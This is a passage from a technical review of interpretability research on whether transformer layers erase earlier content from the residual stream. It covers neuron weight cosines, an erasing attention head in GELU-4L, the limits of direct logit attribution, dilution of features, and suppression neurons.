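The two methods disagree about the first layers of OLMo-1B, one of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze classified. Judging by the weights alone, neurons there strengthen what they read. When Oh and colleagues took the gate and the normalisation into account, the reading and output directions in the strongest pairs opposed each other in every layer except the last, where they reinforced each other. This is nearly the reverse of the depth pattern in the median cosines, but the median covers a whole layer, while this result from Oh and colleagues covers only the 16 neurons with the largest values in each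 layer.

OLMo-1B therefore resembles ungated models more than its weights suggest. In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained, the opposition grows from the first layer to just before the middle. Neurons that strengthen what they read are almost absent in the earliest layers but make up a quarter to a half of each layer in the second half of the network. In their largest model, which has 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons write against what they read, up from half before training. That model has separate embedding and unembedding vectors, so this opposition can't just be a way to stop a leftover token embedding from predicting its own token.

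A neuron could counteract a small change without removing content that is already in the stream. For example, it could write slightly less of what it was already adding, and the stream would still end up with more of that content than before. The measure does show that a count of enrichment and depletion neurons is a poor guide to how a gated layer behaves.

Single neurons also account for only part of this behaviour. Oh and colleagues compared each layer's response matrix, which describes how the layer's output changes with its input, with the matrix's transpose. The two were far more similar than when the researchers randomly shuffled output weights among a layer's neurons. In the middle layers, only about a third of this similarity came from neurons writing along directions they read themselves. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes. Such pairs can erase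 content together even if neither neuron counts as a depletion neuron.

### How the opposition develops in training

Oh and colleagues also tracked the opposition through training. In copies of GPT-2, the strongest pairs in the interior layers turned negative within a few hundred steps, when their values were only a few percent of their final size. The values then grew without changing sign. In OLMo-1B, the signs were also set before the values grew. If the opposition developed only to free space in a stream that was already full, we might expect it to appear later, once the model had learned many features. The opposition could still have one cause early in training and another later.

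When the researchers shuffled the output weights among a layer's neurons partway through training, the output weights slowly adapted to their new input weights, which hardly moved. So training actively maintains the pairing. But the loss often recovered fully when the output weights were only about halfway to the arrangement in an undisturbed model, so the model can do equally well with a different arrangement.

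The strongest pairs did not develop this opposition when Oh and colleagues trained small models on text with the tokens in random order. Such a model can learn little more than how common each token is. It has almost no features to pass between layers, so it has no need to free room. But it also has few wrong guesses to correct, so the result fits either explanation.

In the 405-million-parameter model, about seven in ten neurons write against what they read and barely affect the next-word prediction directly, while neurons in later layers read their output. This makes it less likely that most of the opposition consists of last-minute corrections to the next word. When Oh and colleagues reversed the output weights of opposed neurons, the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. This might well happen if the stream became too noisy to read, but it could also happen because reversing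 a neuron's output reverses any useful information it adds. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this opposition.

They also cite *Weakening neurons*, a September 2026 follow-up by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze. It again sorts the neurons of gated models by their input-output cosines, but compares these with the cosines of mismatched pairs of input and output weights. This baseline shows whether a negative cosine is specific to a neuron's own pair of weights or typical of its layer.

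## Has erasure of one component's output been shown to happen?

Weights alone cannot establish erasure, so Dao and colleagues tested for it by running GELU-4L, a small language model. They found an attention head whose output largely disappears from the stream two layers later, identified six heads that remove it, and showed that these heads stop removing it when they cannot read it. This establishes erasure, claim (b), for one head in one model, but not memory management, because no experiment tested whether other components use the output before it disappears, and most of what disappears could be a constant that carries no information.

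GELU-4L is one of several models that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. It has four layers with eight attention heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its general design is the same as GPT-2's, except that it uses separate vectors for embedding and unembedding. Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80% from the web and 20% Python code.

### Measuring how much of an output is left

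To track one component's output through the network, Dao and colleagues introduced the projection ratio,

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is another vector, such as the stream at a later point. The ratio is the share of $b$ that $a$ contains.

Suppose a head writes $b = (2, 1)$ and the stream is then (3, −1). Their dot product is 5 and the squared length of $b$ is also 5, so the ratio is 1 and the head's output is fully present. A later head adds (−1.8, −0.9), for which the same ratio is −0.9. The stream becomes (1.2, −1.9) and its ratio falls to 0.1, so a tenth of the first head's output is left.

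Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would be −1 both for this addition and for (−0.2, −0.1), which removes only a tenth of $b$. The projection ratio for the stream is also the sum of the ratios for everything written to it, so a researcher can work out which components caused a drop.

### One head's output on its way through GELU-4L

Dao and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training text, each 1,024 tokens long, and measured how much of each component's output remained at later points. The clearest case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0 (counting from 0).

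The median ratio is close to 0 before L0H2 writes and about 1 afterwards. It stays near 1 through layer 0's MLP and all of layer 1, then falls to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads write.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2, numbers 2 to 7, consistently write in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. The median ratio of their combined output to L0H2's, measured along L0H2's direction, is −0.907, so they typically remove about 91% of it. At a quarter of positions they remove less than 70%, and at another quarter they remove more than 112.8%, which leaves some of the content with its sign reversed. At the remaining half, they remove at least 91% of the squared strength along L0H2's direction. Dao and colleagues believe that the variation comes mostly from the position in the text, not from what the text is about.

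### Does the removal depend on the writing?

The six heads might write a vector that opposes L0H2's output without reading that output. To rule this out, Dao and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the six heads' value inputs, which determine what information the heads move. The heads' attention weights stayed the same, and every other component still read L0H2's full output.

With the output hidden in this way, the median ratio after layer 2's attention heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The median ratio of each of the six heads also went to nearly zero. Dao and colleagues conclude that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this one path. They suggest that later components also take part, because the ratio falls further after layer 2.

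This is good evidence that the six heads respond to what L0H2 wrote. The case passes three of the five tests for memory management, those for an identified writer, a removal and causal dependence. Dao and colleagues go further and write that the dependence suggests "deliberate overwriting". The experiment shows what triggers the removal, but it can't show why training produced heads that do this.

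### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates a component's effect on the prediction by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to that component's output alone. With the scale of the final normalisation fixed, the logits are exactly the sum of these contributions. The method is popular because one run of the model gives an estimate for every component.

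The sum is correct, but a single term can mislead. Suppose L0H2's output favours the token "bottom" over "top" by 1 logit, and later heads write −0.9 times the same vector. DLA then assigns +1 to L0H2 and a total of −0.9 to the later heads. A reader would think that these components favour different next words, when together they favour "bottom" by only 0.1 logits.

Dao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30 samples of training text. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and used DLA to measure how much L0H2 favoured one over the other. They did the same for the six erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depends on L0H2 through the value inputs. The two sets of figures had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both. An earlier analysis by the same researchers counted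 everything the six heads write and found a correlation of only −0.159, presumably because these heads also do much that is unrelated to L0H2.

The slope means that the six heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on the logits, even though they remove about 91% of its output from the stream. The two figures can differ because the projection ratio covers only the direction of L0H2's output, while the logits also depend on whatever the six heads write at right angles to it. The slope also leaves out the part of the erasure that does not depend on L0H2. On average, about 39% of the apparent effect survives this path, so the claim that L0H2 has no direct effect on predictions is too strong unless later layers remove the rest.

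### The "top or bottom" prompt

To show how badly DLA can mislead, Dao and colleagues searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and chose "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins many Python names. Such tokens are easy to find. Among 50,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.19 with it, more than four times the typical size of 0.044.

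They then wrote a prompt for each token that makes it the natural next word, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L correctly ranks "bottom" first and "top" second, with a difference of 1.07 logits. DLA attributes a substantial share of this difference to L0H2. Across the four prompts, the head appears to favour the right answer by 0.25 to 1.0 logits, which would multiply that answer's probability relative to the runner-up by 1.28 to 2.7.

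To get "bottom" from the prompt, a component has to use the fact that the text has already mentioned the top. L0H2 does not use that fact. When Dao and colleagues replaced its input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times for each prompt, its DLA still favoured "bottom" by about the same amount. The same replacement greatly changed the DLA of the four heads that had the highest attributions on these prompts.

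This experiment shows that L0H2 isn't working out the answer. It does not by itself rule out that the head influences the prediction, because the head could push every prediction towards "bottom" regardless of the text. The projection ratios and the correlation are evidence that this push mostly fails to reach the prediction. A more direct test would be to delete L0H2's output and see whether the model still prefers "bottom" by 1.07 logits, but Dao and colleagues do not report one.

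They advise researchers who use DLA to vary the prompts so that different tokens are correct. A constant push towards "bottom" raises a head's attribution when "bottom" is correct and lowers it when "top" is correct, so it averages out. They also advise combining DLA with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and recomputes the rest of the network. This measures the component's direct effect together with any cancellation by later components. Finally, they suggest re-examining earlier studies that reported high attributions for heads in early layers.

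*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, describes MLP layers that partly undo the output of attention layers. It independently gives a similar warning that a layer's direct effect on the logits is not enough to interpret its output.

### Opposing contributions without erasure

Large opposing contributions are common in other models too. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the predictions of 18 models into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin then removed the components with the largest contributions from a model with the same shape as GPT-2 Small. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of what DLA implied, because the remaining components changed their output in response.

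But two components can push a token in opposite directions without either one reading the other's output. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled examples, for instance that the label is A if two numbers sum to more than 7. Some heads ("writers") favoured the correct label, and others ("cancellers") favoured the wrong one.

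If the cancellers worked by reading the writers' output and writing its negative, they would have nothing to cancel without the writers, so deleting both groups would have the same effect as deleting the writers alone. In the smallest model, on one of the two types of rule, deleting the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 (measured as a difference in log probability), and deleting the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Deleting both left it almost unchanged, which is close to the sum of the two separate effects. In all six combinations of model and rule type, the joint effect was within 0.09 of that sum. Most of the cancellers' effect against the correct label therefore does not depend on the writers' output, and despite their name, they are not erasing heads of the kind found in GELU-4L.

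### Did any component use L0H2's output first?

Dao and colleagues' definition requires that other components use an output before it is removed. Their experiments show that L0H2's output is written and then removed, but don't identify a component that uses it in between. They say that the head's function is "not totally clear" and that the head resembles a positional information head, one whose output depends on where a token is in the text. They leave the head's function, and what happens to the freed space, to future work.

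Other components could use L0H2's output, because the layer 0 MLP and everything in layer 1 read the stream while that output is at full strength. To test whether they do, one could subtract the output from what these components read, leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the predictions get worse.

Dao and colleagues also ran most of the experiment needed to test whether erasing helps the model read unrelated features. When they hid L0H2's output from the six heads, most of it stayed in the stream. But they measured only how much stayed, not whether it raised the loss or made neurons fire by mistake.

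### Information or a constant offset?

The "top or bottom" experiment also raises doubt about what the six heads erase. L0H2's attribution barely changed when unrelated text replaced its input, so its output carries little information about the text, at least along the directions tested. The output could still vary with position, because the replacement texts had the same length. If it does, other components could use it to determine a token's position, and removing it later would fit memory management. If L0H2 writes nearly the same vector everywhere, that vector carries almost no information and removing it frees little space, as with the constant offset that GPT-2's frequently active neurons may correct.

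We can't tell these cases apart from the 91% figure alone. Suppose L0H2 writes (3, 1) at half of the positions and (3, −1) at the other half. The first coordinate is constant, so all the information is in the second. A later head that spreads its attention over many positions reads roughly the average, (3, 0), and if it scales that by −1, it writes (−3, 0). The projection ratio of that output is −0.9, close to what Dao and colleagues found. By this measure the head has erased 90% of L0H2's output, even though all the information is still in the stream.

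This head would also pass the causal test, because it would write nothing along that direction if L0H2's output were removed from its input. The correlation of −0.702 does not rule out such a head either. Even if L0H2 wrote the same vector everywhere, its attribution would vary between positions because the two most likely tokens vary.

Subtracting L0H2's average output before computing the ratio would settle the matter simply, because the ratio would then cover only the part that varies. It would also help to know where the six heads attend, since a head that attends mostly to its own position can remove the varying part as well, but one that attends broadly averages much of it away. The paper doesn't report the adjusted ratio or where the heads attend.

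If the erased part turns out to be mostly constant, the six heads may just be correcting the prediction, as OPT's token detectors may do. If L0H2's output stayed in the stream, it would make "bottom", "State" and "Church" more likely whatever the text.

Dao and colleagues examined every component and reported L0H2, the one with the most interesting results, so their study shows that erasure can happen but not how common it is. They acknowledge this in the version published at a 2024 workshop, where they call for research on other components and model sizes.

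### Is there anything similar in larger models?

No published study seems to have repeated the whole procedure in a larger model, from identifying a writer to finding the components that erase its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report a partial parallel in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. When they deleted single attention heads, some of the compensation came from neurons that normally erase earlier output. Only a few neurons do this on any given prompt, and they differ between prompts, whereas the erasing heads in GELU-4L are a fixed group of six.

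The closest result concerns whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the stream, counting each attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, the outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2. The outputs of layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, far less than the 91% in GELU-4L.

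In the larger models, unlike in GELU-4L, MLP layers do most of the reversal, while attention layers tend to reinforce each other. The two model families without the pattern are Microsoft's Phi and GPT-2, and GELU-4L shares GPT-2's design.

To test causal dependence, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's output in the input to the next, from zero to twice its normal size. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer wrote in the opposite direction, in a roughly linear relationship. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. A component that only clears what it reads would have written nothing in that direction, so the next layer seems to bring the content closer to some usual level. However, the researchers warn that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs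 in normal use.

The reversal is also selective. For pairs of opposing layers, the researchers calculated how the later layer responds to a small change along various directions in its input. They then picked the fifty directions that contribute most to the earlier layer's output, accounting for a little over 15% of its squared length. Many responses were close to −1, the value that cancels the change completely, while others were around 0.5, which strengthens it. Cancelling a small change differs from removing content that is already there, a caveat that also applies to the measurements by Oh and colleagues.

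In OLMo-7B, the opposition between layers was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%. We would expect this delay if the opposition is memory management caused by crowding. But a model would also need some training before its later layers could correct wrong guesses from earlier ones.

The order of the layers fits less well with the idea that erasure frees room. Patrawala and colleagues point out that content reversed by the very next layer is available to only one layer, while a model could free room after several layers had used the content. In GELU-4L, L0H2's output lasts longer, and all of layer 1 can read it. For the larger models, the researchers suggest instead, without having tested it, that each layer writes candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred",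 "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

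## Does written information disappear from the residual stream in larger models?

The clearest case of erasure comes from a model with only four layers. In models with billions of parameters, one study found that some information becomes unreadable within a few layers, and another found that many layers in the first half of the network add vectors that point against the current residual stream. Both findings are consistent with erasure, but neither study traced the loss of a particular feature to a component that writes its negative. A feature can also become hard to read even if no component removes it.

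### Three ways for a feature to fade

Suppose the residual stream at some token is (3, 0, 4), and the 3 along the first axis represents an earlier feature. The stream's length is 5, so the feature's size relative to that length is 0.6. Later components could reduce this value by deleting the feature, rotating it into another direction, or diluting it by making the rest of the stream larger.

| Process | What later components add | New stream | Size along the old direction, divided by the stream's length | Cosine of the addition with the old stream |
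|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Rotation | (−3, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 4) | 0 | −0.42 |
| Dilution | (0, 12, 0) | (3, 12, 4) | 0.23 | 0 |

Deletion destroys the information. Rotation moves it to the second axis, where a component with suitable weights can still read it. Dilution leaves the feature at its full strength of 3, but other content has become larger than it.

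A measurement along the old direction gives zero for both deletion and rotation. The cosine in the last column is negative for both, so it can rule out pure dilution but can't tell deletion from rotation. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the stream, can find a rotated feature if its training data include rotated streams. It can also find a diluted feature if the new content doesn't overlap with it too much.

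### Token identity at the ends of words

Language models often receive words split into tokens that have no meaning on their own. Llama-2-7b, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and has to combine them into the word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured which tokens can still be read from the residual stream as the model does this. They trained linear probes, which multiply the stream vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each probe reads one layer and predicts the token at one relative position, from three tokens back to one ahead.

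The researchers tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly. At the last token of a prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. The same drop occurred at the ends of about 80,600 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b.

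The loss of the preceding tokens is especially relevant to claim (b). Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about "Star" in the stream at "Wars" must have come from a head. When that information becomes unreadable, the model may have lost a component's output, not just the original embedding that OPT's token-suppressing neurons write against. The timing is also consistent with memory management, because the model may have little use for the separate tokens once it has combined them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may overwrite them as it forms a representation of the whole name.

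The drop doesn't seem to come from a lack of training examples. The first and middle tokens of the same subjects show a much smaller drop, and the subjects' token sequences are about as common in the probes' training text as other sequences. When a subject is a single token, the preceding token remains readable nearly 100% of the time.

However, the effect does not identify individual words reliably. Feucht and colleagues built a score from the fall in the probes' probabilities between layers 1 and 9 and used it to search for sequences that the model treats as units. On Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences they found for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, and the search found less than 2% of all such words. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names, perhaps because its vocabulary is four times as large and it splits fewer words.

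The probes also can't rule out rotation. Each one is a single linear map that has to work at every position in ordinary text. If the model stores token identity along different directions at the ends of words, a probe may fail there even though the information is still in the stream. The probes must have seen many word endings in training, since these make up nearly a third of the tokens in the Wikipedia test, but one map may not fit both word endings and other positions. Probes trained only on word endings would be a better test. If they failed too, rotation would be a much less likely explanation.

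### How much can dilution explain?

As an alternative to erasure, Heimersheim and Turner propose that old content stays in the stream but becomes a smaller part of it as later layers make the stream grow. They measured growth of 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which halves the normalised size of a feature of constant length in 16 layers. Dilution is much faster in GPT-2 Small, where the spread of the stream's entries grows roughly eightfold from the first layer to the last, or about 21% per layer. At that rate, a constant feature loses half its normalised size in less than four layers.

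This growth doesn't require any component to oppose earlier content. If a layer writes a vector at right angles to the stream and 0.3 times as long, the stream's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or 4.4%, which is almost exactly the rate in GPT2-XL.

Dilution alone can make a feature unreadable. GPT2-XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and the length of its vector grows from about 30 to over 200 across the layers. If the other content points in random directions, it adds an error to any reading of about the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{1600} = 40$, so the error grows from about 0.75 to 5. A feature of strength 5 is nearly seven times as large as the typical error at first, but no larger than the error by the end. Trained components may read features more accurately than this estimate suggests.

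If the Llama models' residual streams grew at GPT2-XL's rate, dilution would shrink the normalised size of a constant feature by only 30% between layers 1 and 9. Their streams may grow faster in these layers, but growth that is equal at all tokens can't explain why word endings lose so much more token identity than other tokens. The stream would have to grow faster at word endings, or fill up there with content that overlaps with the token directions. This is quite possible, since earlier studies of factual recall found that early layers gather information about an entity at its last token.

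A researcher could distinguish erasure from dilution by measuring how much of a token's direction remains in the stream before normalisation. Dao and colleagues' projection ratio does this for a component's output in GELU-4L, so dilution can't account for the drop they found.

### Layers that write against the stream

If earlier information were only diluted, the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and what the stream already holds would be zero. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this similarity in Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion. They averaged it over ten maths word problems, for whole layers and separately for attention and MLP outputs.

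The pattern is similar in all these models. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then mostly negative until about the middle of the network, where it abruptly turns positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as features being erased and positive values as features being strengthened. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs also become much smaller relative to the stream at about the same point, and stay small until the last few layers.

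Gerstner and Schütze found nearly the reverse of this order in the weights of gated neurons, whose median cosines are positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. This order fits better with measurements by Oh and colleagues, in which neurons in ungated models oppose their own input most strongly just before the middle of the model.

Negative cosines can occur in a growing stream. Suppose a layer writes a vector $r$ times as long as the stream, at a cosine of $c$ to it. The layer then changes the stream along its own direction by a fraction $rc$, and the stream's length grows by a factor of

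$$\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2} .$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $c = -0.1$, the layer removes 3% of the stream along its current direction, but the stream still gets 1.5% longer. It gets shorter only if $c$ is below $-r/2$. Erasure and dilution can therefore happen in the same layer.

But the cosine between a layer's update and the stream doesn't determine what the layer removed. Take a stream that holds 100 features at right angles to each other, each with a strength of 1, so its length is 10. If a layer fully erases three of them and writes six new ones at the same strength, the cosine is −0.1. If it instead weakens all 100 by 3% and writes enough new content to bring the stream to the same final length, the cosine is also −0.1. If a layer erases three features and doubles the strength of three others, the cosine is zero, so the layers with cosines near zero may be erasing features too.

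Csordás and colleagues point out that superposition may make their interpretation less reliable and that the cosine doesn't detect new features. A layer may also only be shrinking a constant part of the stream, and this problem applies to Dao and colleagues' result for GELU-4L too. Stream vectors at different tokens share much of their direction, so the average stream would have to be subtracted first.

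The timing of the negative cosines fits memory management somewhat poorly. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at one token with an average vector, one layer at a time, to find out how long the model depends on that token. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards. So the layers' outputs point against the stream while other positions still use its contents, and start to strengthen it once they mostly no longer do. Memory management is still possible, however, because a layer could clear one feature while others at the same token are still in use, and there is little reason to free room late in the network.

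The researchers also found that layers in the second half depend very little on each other's outputs. They infer that the information these layers need must all be in the stream at once, so the stream's width might be an important bottleneck. This supports claim (a) only indirectly, because they did not vary the width.

### Following features from layer to layer

Researchers can also identify features first and then check how many layers they last. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and compare the dictionaries of successive layers to see which features continue.

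Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, tracked features from layer to layer in GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens of text. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. By this standard, a feature for the word "panic" lasted through the first six layers, but more than half of the features disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the stream.

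Most of these disappearances could happen without any loss of information. Suppose a rare feature splits into two more specific ones in the next layer, each active in half of the original cases. Each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, so the original counts as gone, although the two new features together carry the same information. Balcells and colleagues also tested whether vanished features were still in the stream but missing from the next layer's dictionary. They measured how much of the old direction the next autoencoder had failed to reconstruct and found no sign of the missing features. This suggests that the old direction is empty or that other features now account for it. The researchers think the features may have split or merged.

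Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found quite a different pattern in the late layers in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each feature active in the stream of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most similar direction in the previous layer's stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP and more came from the previous layer's stream. The two studies used different models, and Laptev and colleagues used a looser test for continuity, requiring only that the closest match also be active.

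Larger models may keep features across more layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) applies a single autoencoder to the residual streams of all layers and reports that features are more often active at several layers in larger models. In these models, the streams of neighbouring layers are also more similar.

But similarity between the streams at neighbouring layers is weak evidence about erasure, because one layer changes a large sum only slightly, whether it adds a contribution or replaces one. If the stream consists of 20 equally long contributions at right angles and a layer adds a 21st, the old and new streams have a cosine of 0.98. If the layer instead replaces one of the 20 with something new, the cosine is still 0.95. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) makes the related point, using a different similarity measure, that even if every layer wrote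 something unrelated to what the others wrote, the streams would be so similar that any number of layers would count as fewer than two distinct ones.

Measurements of single entries in the stream are just as hard to interpret. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed each of the 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B's stream. An entry's value in one layer correlated strongly with its value in the next, but the mutual information between the two, which also captures nonlinear relationships, dropped sharply in the early layers. Because the measurement covers one entry at a time, the drop could mean either that information was lost or that it moved to other entries. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes it.

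A crosscoder handles rotation better. It is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers at once, so each feature has one activation but a separate direction and strength for every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model at Anthropic. Most features peaked in strength at a particular layer. Some faded suddenly, but many did so gradually and remained substantial across most of the network. The researchers present these results as preliminary.

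The gradual fading could be dilution. Lindsey and colleagues scaled each layer's activations separately before training, so a feature of constant length would appear to shrink as the stream grew. But dilution would make all features fade at the rate the stream grows, so it can't easily explain why some fade suddenly while others in the same layers don't.

The features' directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where the features stayed strong, but drift doesn't prove removal either. If a feature lies along (1, 0) and a later component adds (0, 1) whenever the feature is active, the feature's direction becomes (1, 1), which is a turn of 45 degrees with nothing removed. Only a turn of 90 degrees or more would require a component to cancel the original part.

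### Does any later output oppose an identified feature?

Laptev and colleagues had dictionaries for both the stream and the components' outputs, which is most of what they needed to look for a component that opposes a known feature. But their method keeps only the match with the highest cosine, and a component that erases a feature writes along a direction whose cosine with the feature's is close to −1. They also started from features that were present and searched backwards for their origins, so they never started from a feature that had just vanished. Searching the same dictionaries for the most negative cosines would be an easy first step.

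A newer method could miss erasure for a different reason. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. They found that features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with comparable methods in eight language models. But a feature that the next layer completely erases may do little to help predict that layer's features, so the method could leave it out.

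The closest existing test is another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who trained a crosscoder on the stream just before an MLP layer and on that layer's output. Some of the crosscoder's features were present only in the stream, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. If the MLP erased a feature, that feature would be present in both, with opposite directions. The two directions of the shared features were positively related on average, but only weakly and with a lot of variation.

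This counts against the idea that MLP layers mostly erase the features they share with the stream. It fits Gerstner and Schütze's finding that strengthening neurons outnumber weakening ones, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers relay many features along a different axis. But because the average is only weakly positive and the variation is wide, a sizeable minority of features could still have opposed directions. Those features would be the natural candidates for a causal test.

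An intervention by Csordás and colleagues could serve as such a test for whole layers. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread further, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. Some pairs of layers interacted strongly even when they were far apart, so a layer's output can affect much later layers directly. However, they measured only the size of the change, not its direction. If a later layer had been cancelling the contribution, its output would shift towards that contribution once it was removed from the layer's input. Comparing the direction of the shift with that of the contribution would distinguish cancelling an earlier output from using it, including in the distant pairs that Patrawala and colleagues did not test in their study of neighbouring layers.

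## Do components cancel earlier output to free room, or for other reasons?

In the cases that researchers understand best, cancelling earlier output makes the model less confident, stops it from repeating words, or removes a signal that most layers need but the last ones don't. These cases are evidence against claim (c), which explains erasure in general by a shortage of room in the stream. But nearly all of them are in the last few layers, where little computation remains that could use any freed room, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the network.

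### Lowering guesses that are too confident

A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a related group of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found one that suppresses years and another that suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Prediction neurons do the opposite and raise the logits of such groups. In GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, with a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five training runs and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Because Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding vectors, its suppression neurons can't just be removing leftover token embeddings.

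Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress than when it doesn't, although we might expect them to fire when those tokens would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the neurons fire when a token from the group is plausible but not certain.

Lowering a guess that is usually right can still reduce the loss. Suppose a year follows in 60% of cases of a certain kind, but the model gives years a probability of 90%. Its average loss on the question of whether a year comes next is then

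$$-0.6 \ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98 .$$

If a suppression neuron lowers the years' logits by 1.8, their probability falls to 60% and the loss falls to 0.67, even though a year follows in most cases where the neuron fires. We wouldn't expect a neuron that clears out finished content to fire mainly where the prediction is still correct and the unembedding is about to use it.

Suppression neurons may not erase in the sense of claim (b). Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same group of tokens, and suggest that they work as an ensemble whose partly independent errors average out. If so, a suppression neuron could estimate from the text how likely the next token is to be a year, without reading what the prediction neurons wrote.

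*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides a language model's computation into stages and calls the last one "residual sharpening". In every model it covers, suppression neurons are densest in the final layers. The paper suggests that they may delete features built earlier, lower the probability of invalid tokens, or calibrate the model's confidence. Only deleting features could be a way to free room in the residual stream. The other two should affect the prediction in opposite ways, since ruling out invalid tokens concentrates probability on fewer tokens and correcting overconfidence spreads it out.

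Looped transformers run the same layers several times. If suppression neurons free room, they should be most useful in these repeated layers, which have to work with the same directions on every pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they are there in one model, Ouro. In the other looped models, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in a final part that runs only once. The result in the other models favours the view that these neurons adjust the prediction. However, the count covers only neurons with a clear effect on the vocabulary, so it would miss a neuron that erases an intermediate feature.

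Removing content can also change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, as with OLMo-7B's entropy neurons. In the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons whose output weights point in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.886). Forcing the neuron in the last layer to fire strongly raised the scale $\sigma$ of the final normalisation and made the prediction less certain. The neuron one layer earlier lowered the scale and made the prediction more certain. A neuron can lower the scale only by writing partly against what the stream already holds, so this neuron does remove content, but the benefit comes from the smaller scale rather than from less overlap between features.

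### A head that acts against repeated words

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) is one of the most thoroughly explained components of any language model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its role with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

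Elhage and colleagues had pointed to heads that attend mostly to the present token, since the negative of another token's content may have nothing to cancel. L10H7 avoids this problem because its query depends on which token the stream currently predicts. It attends to an earlier occurrence of that token, so the negative it writes matches a prediction already in the stream.

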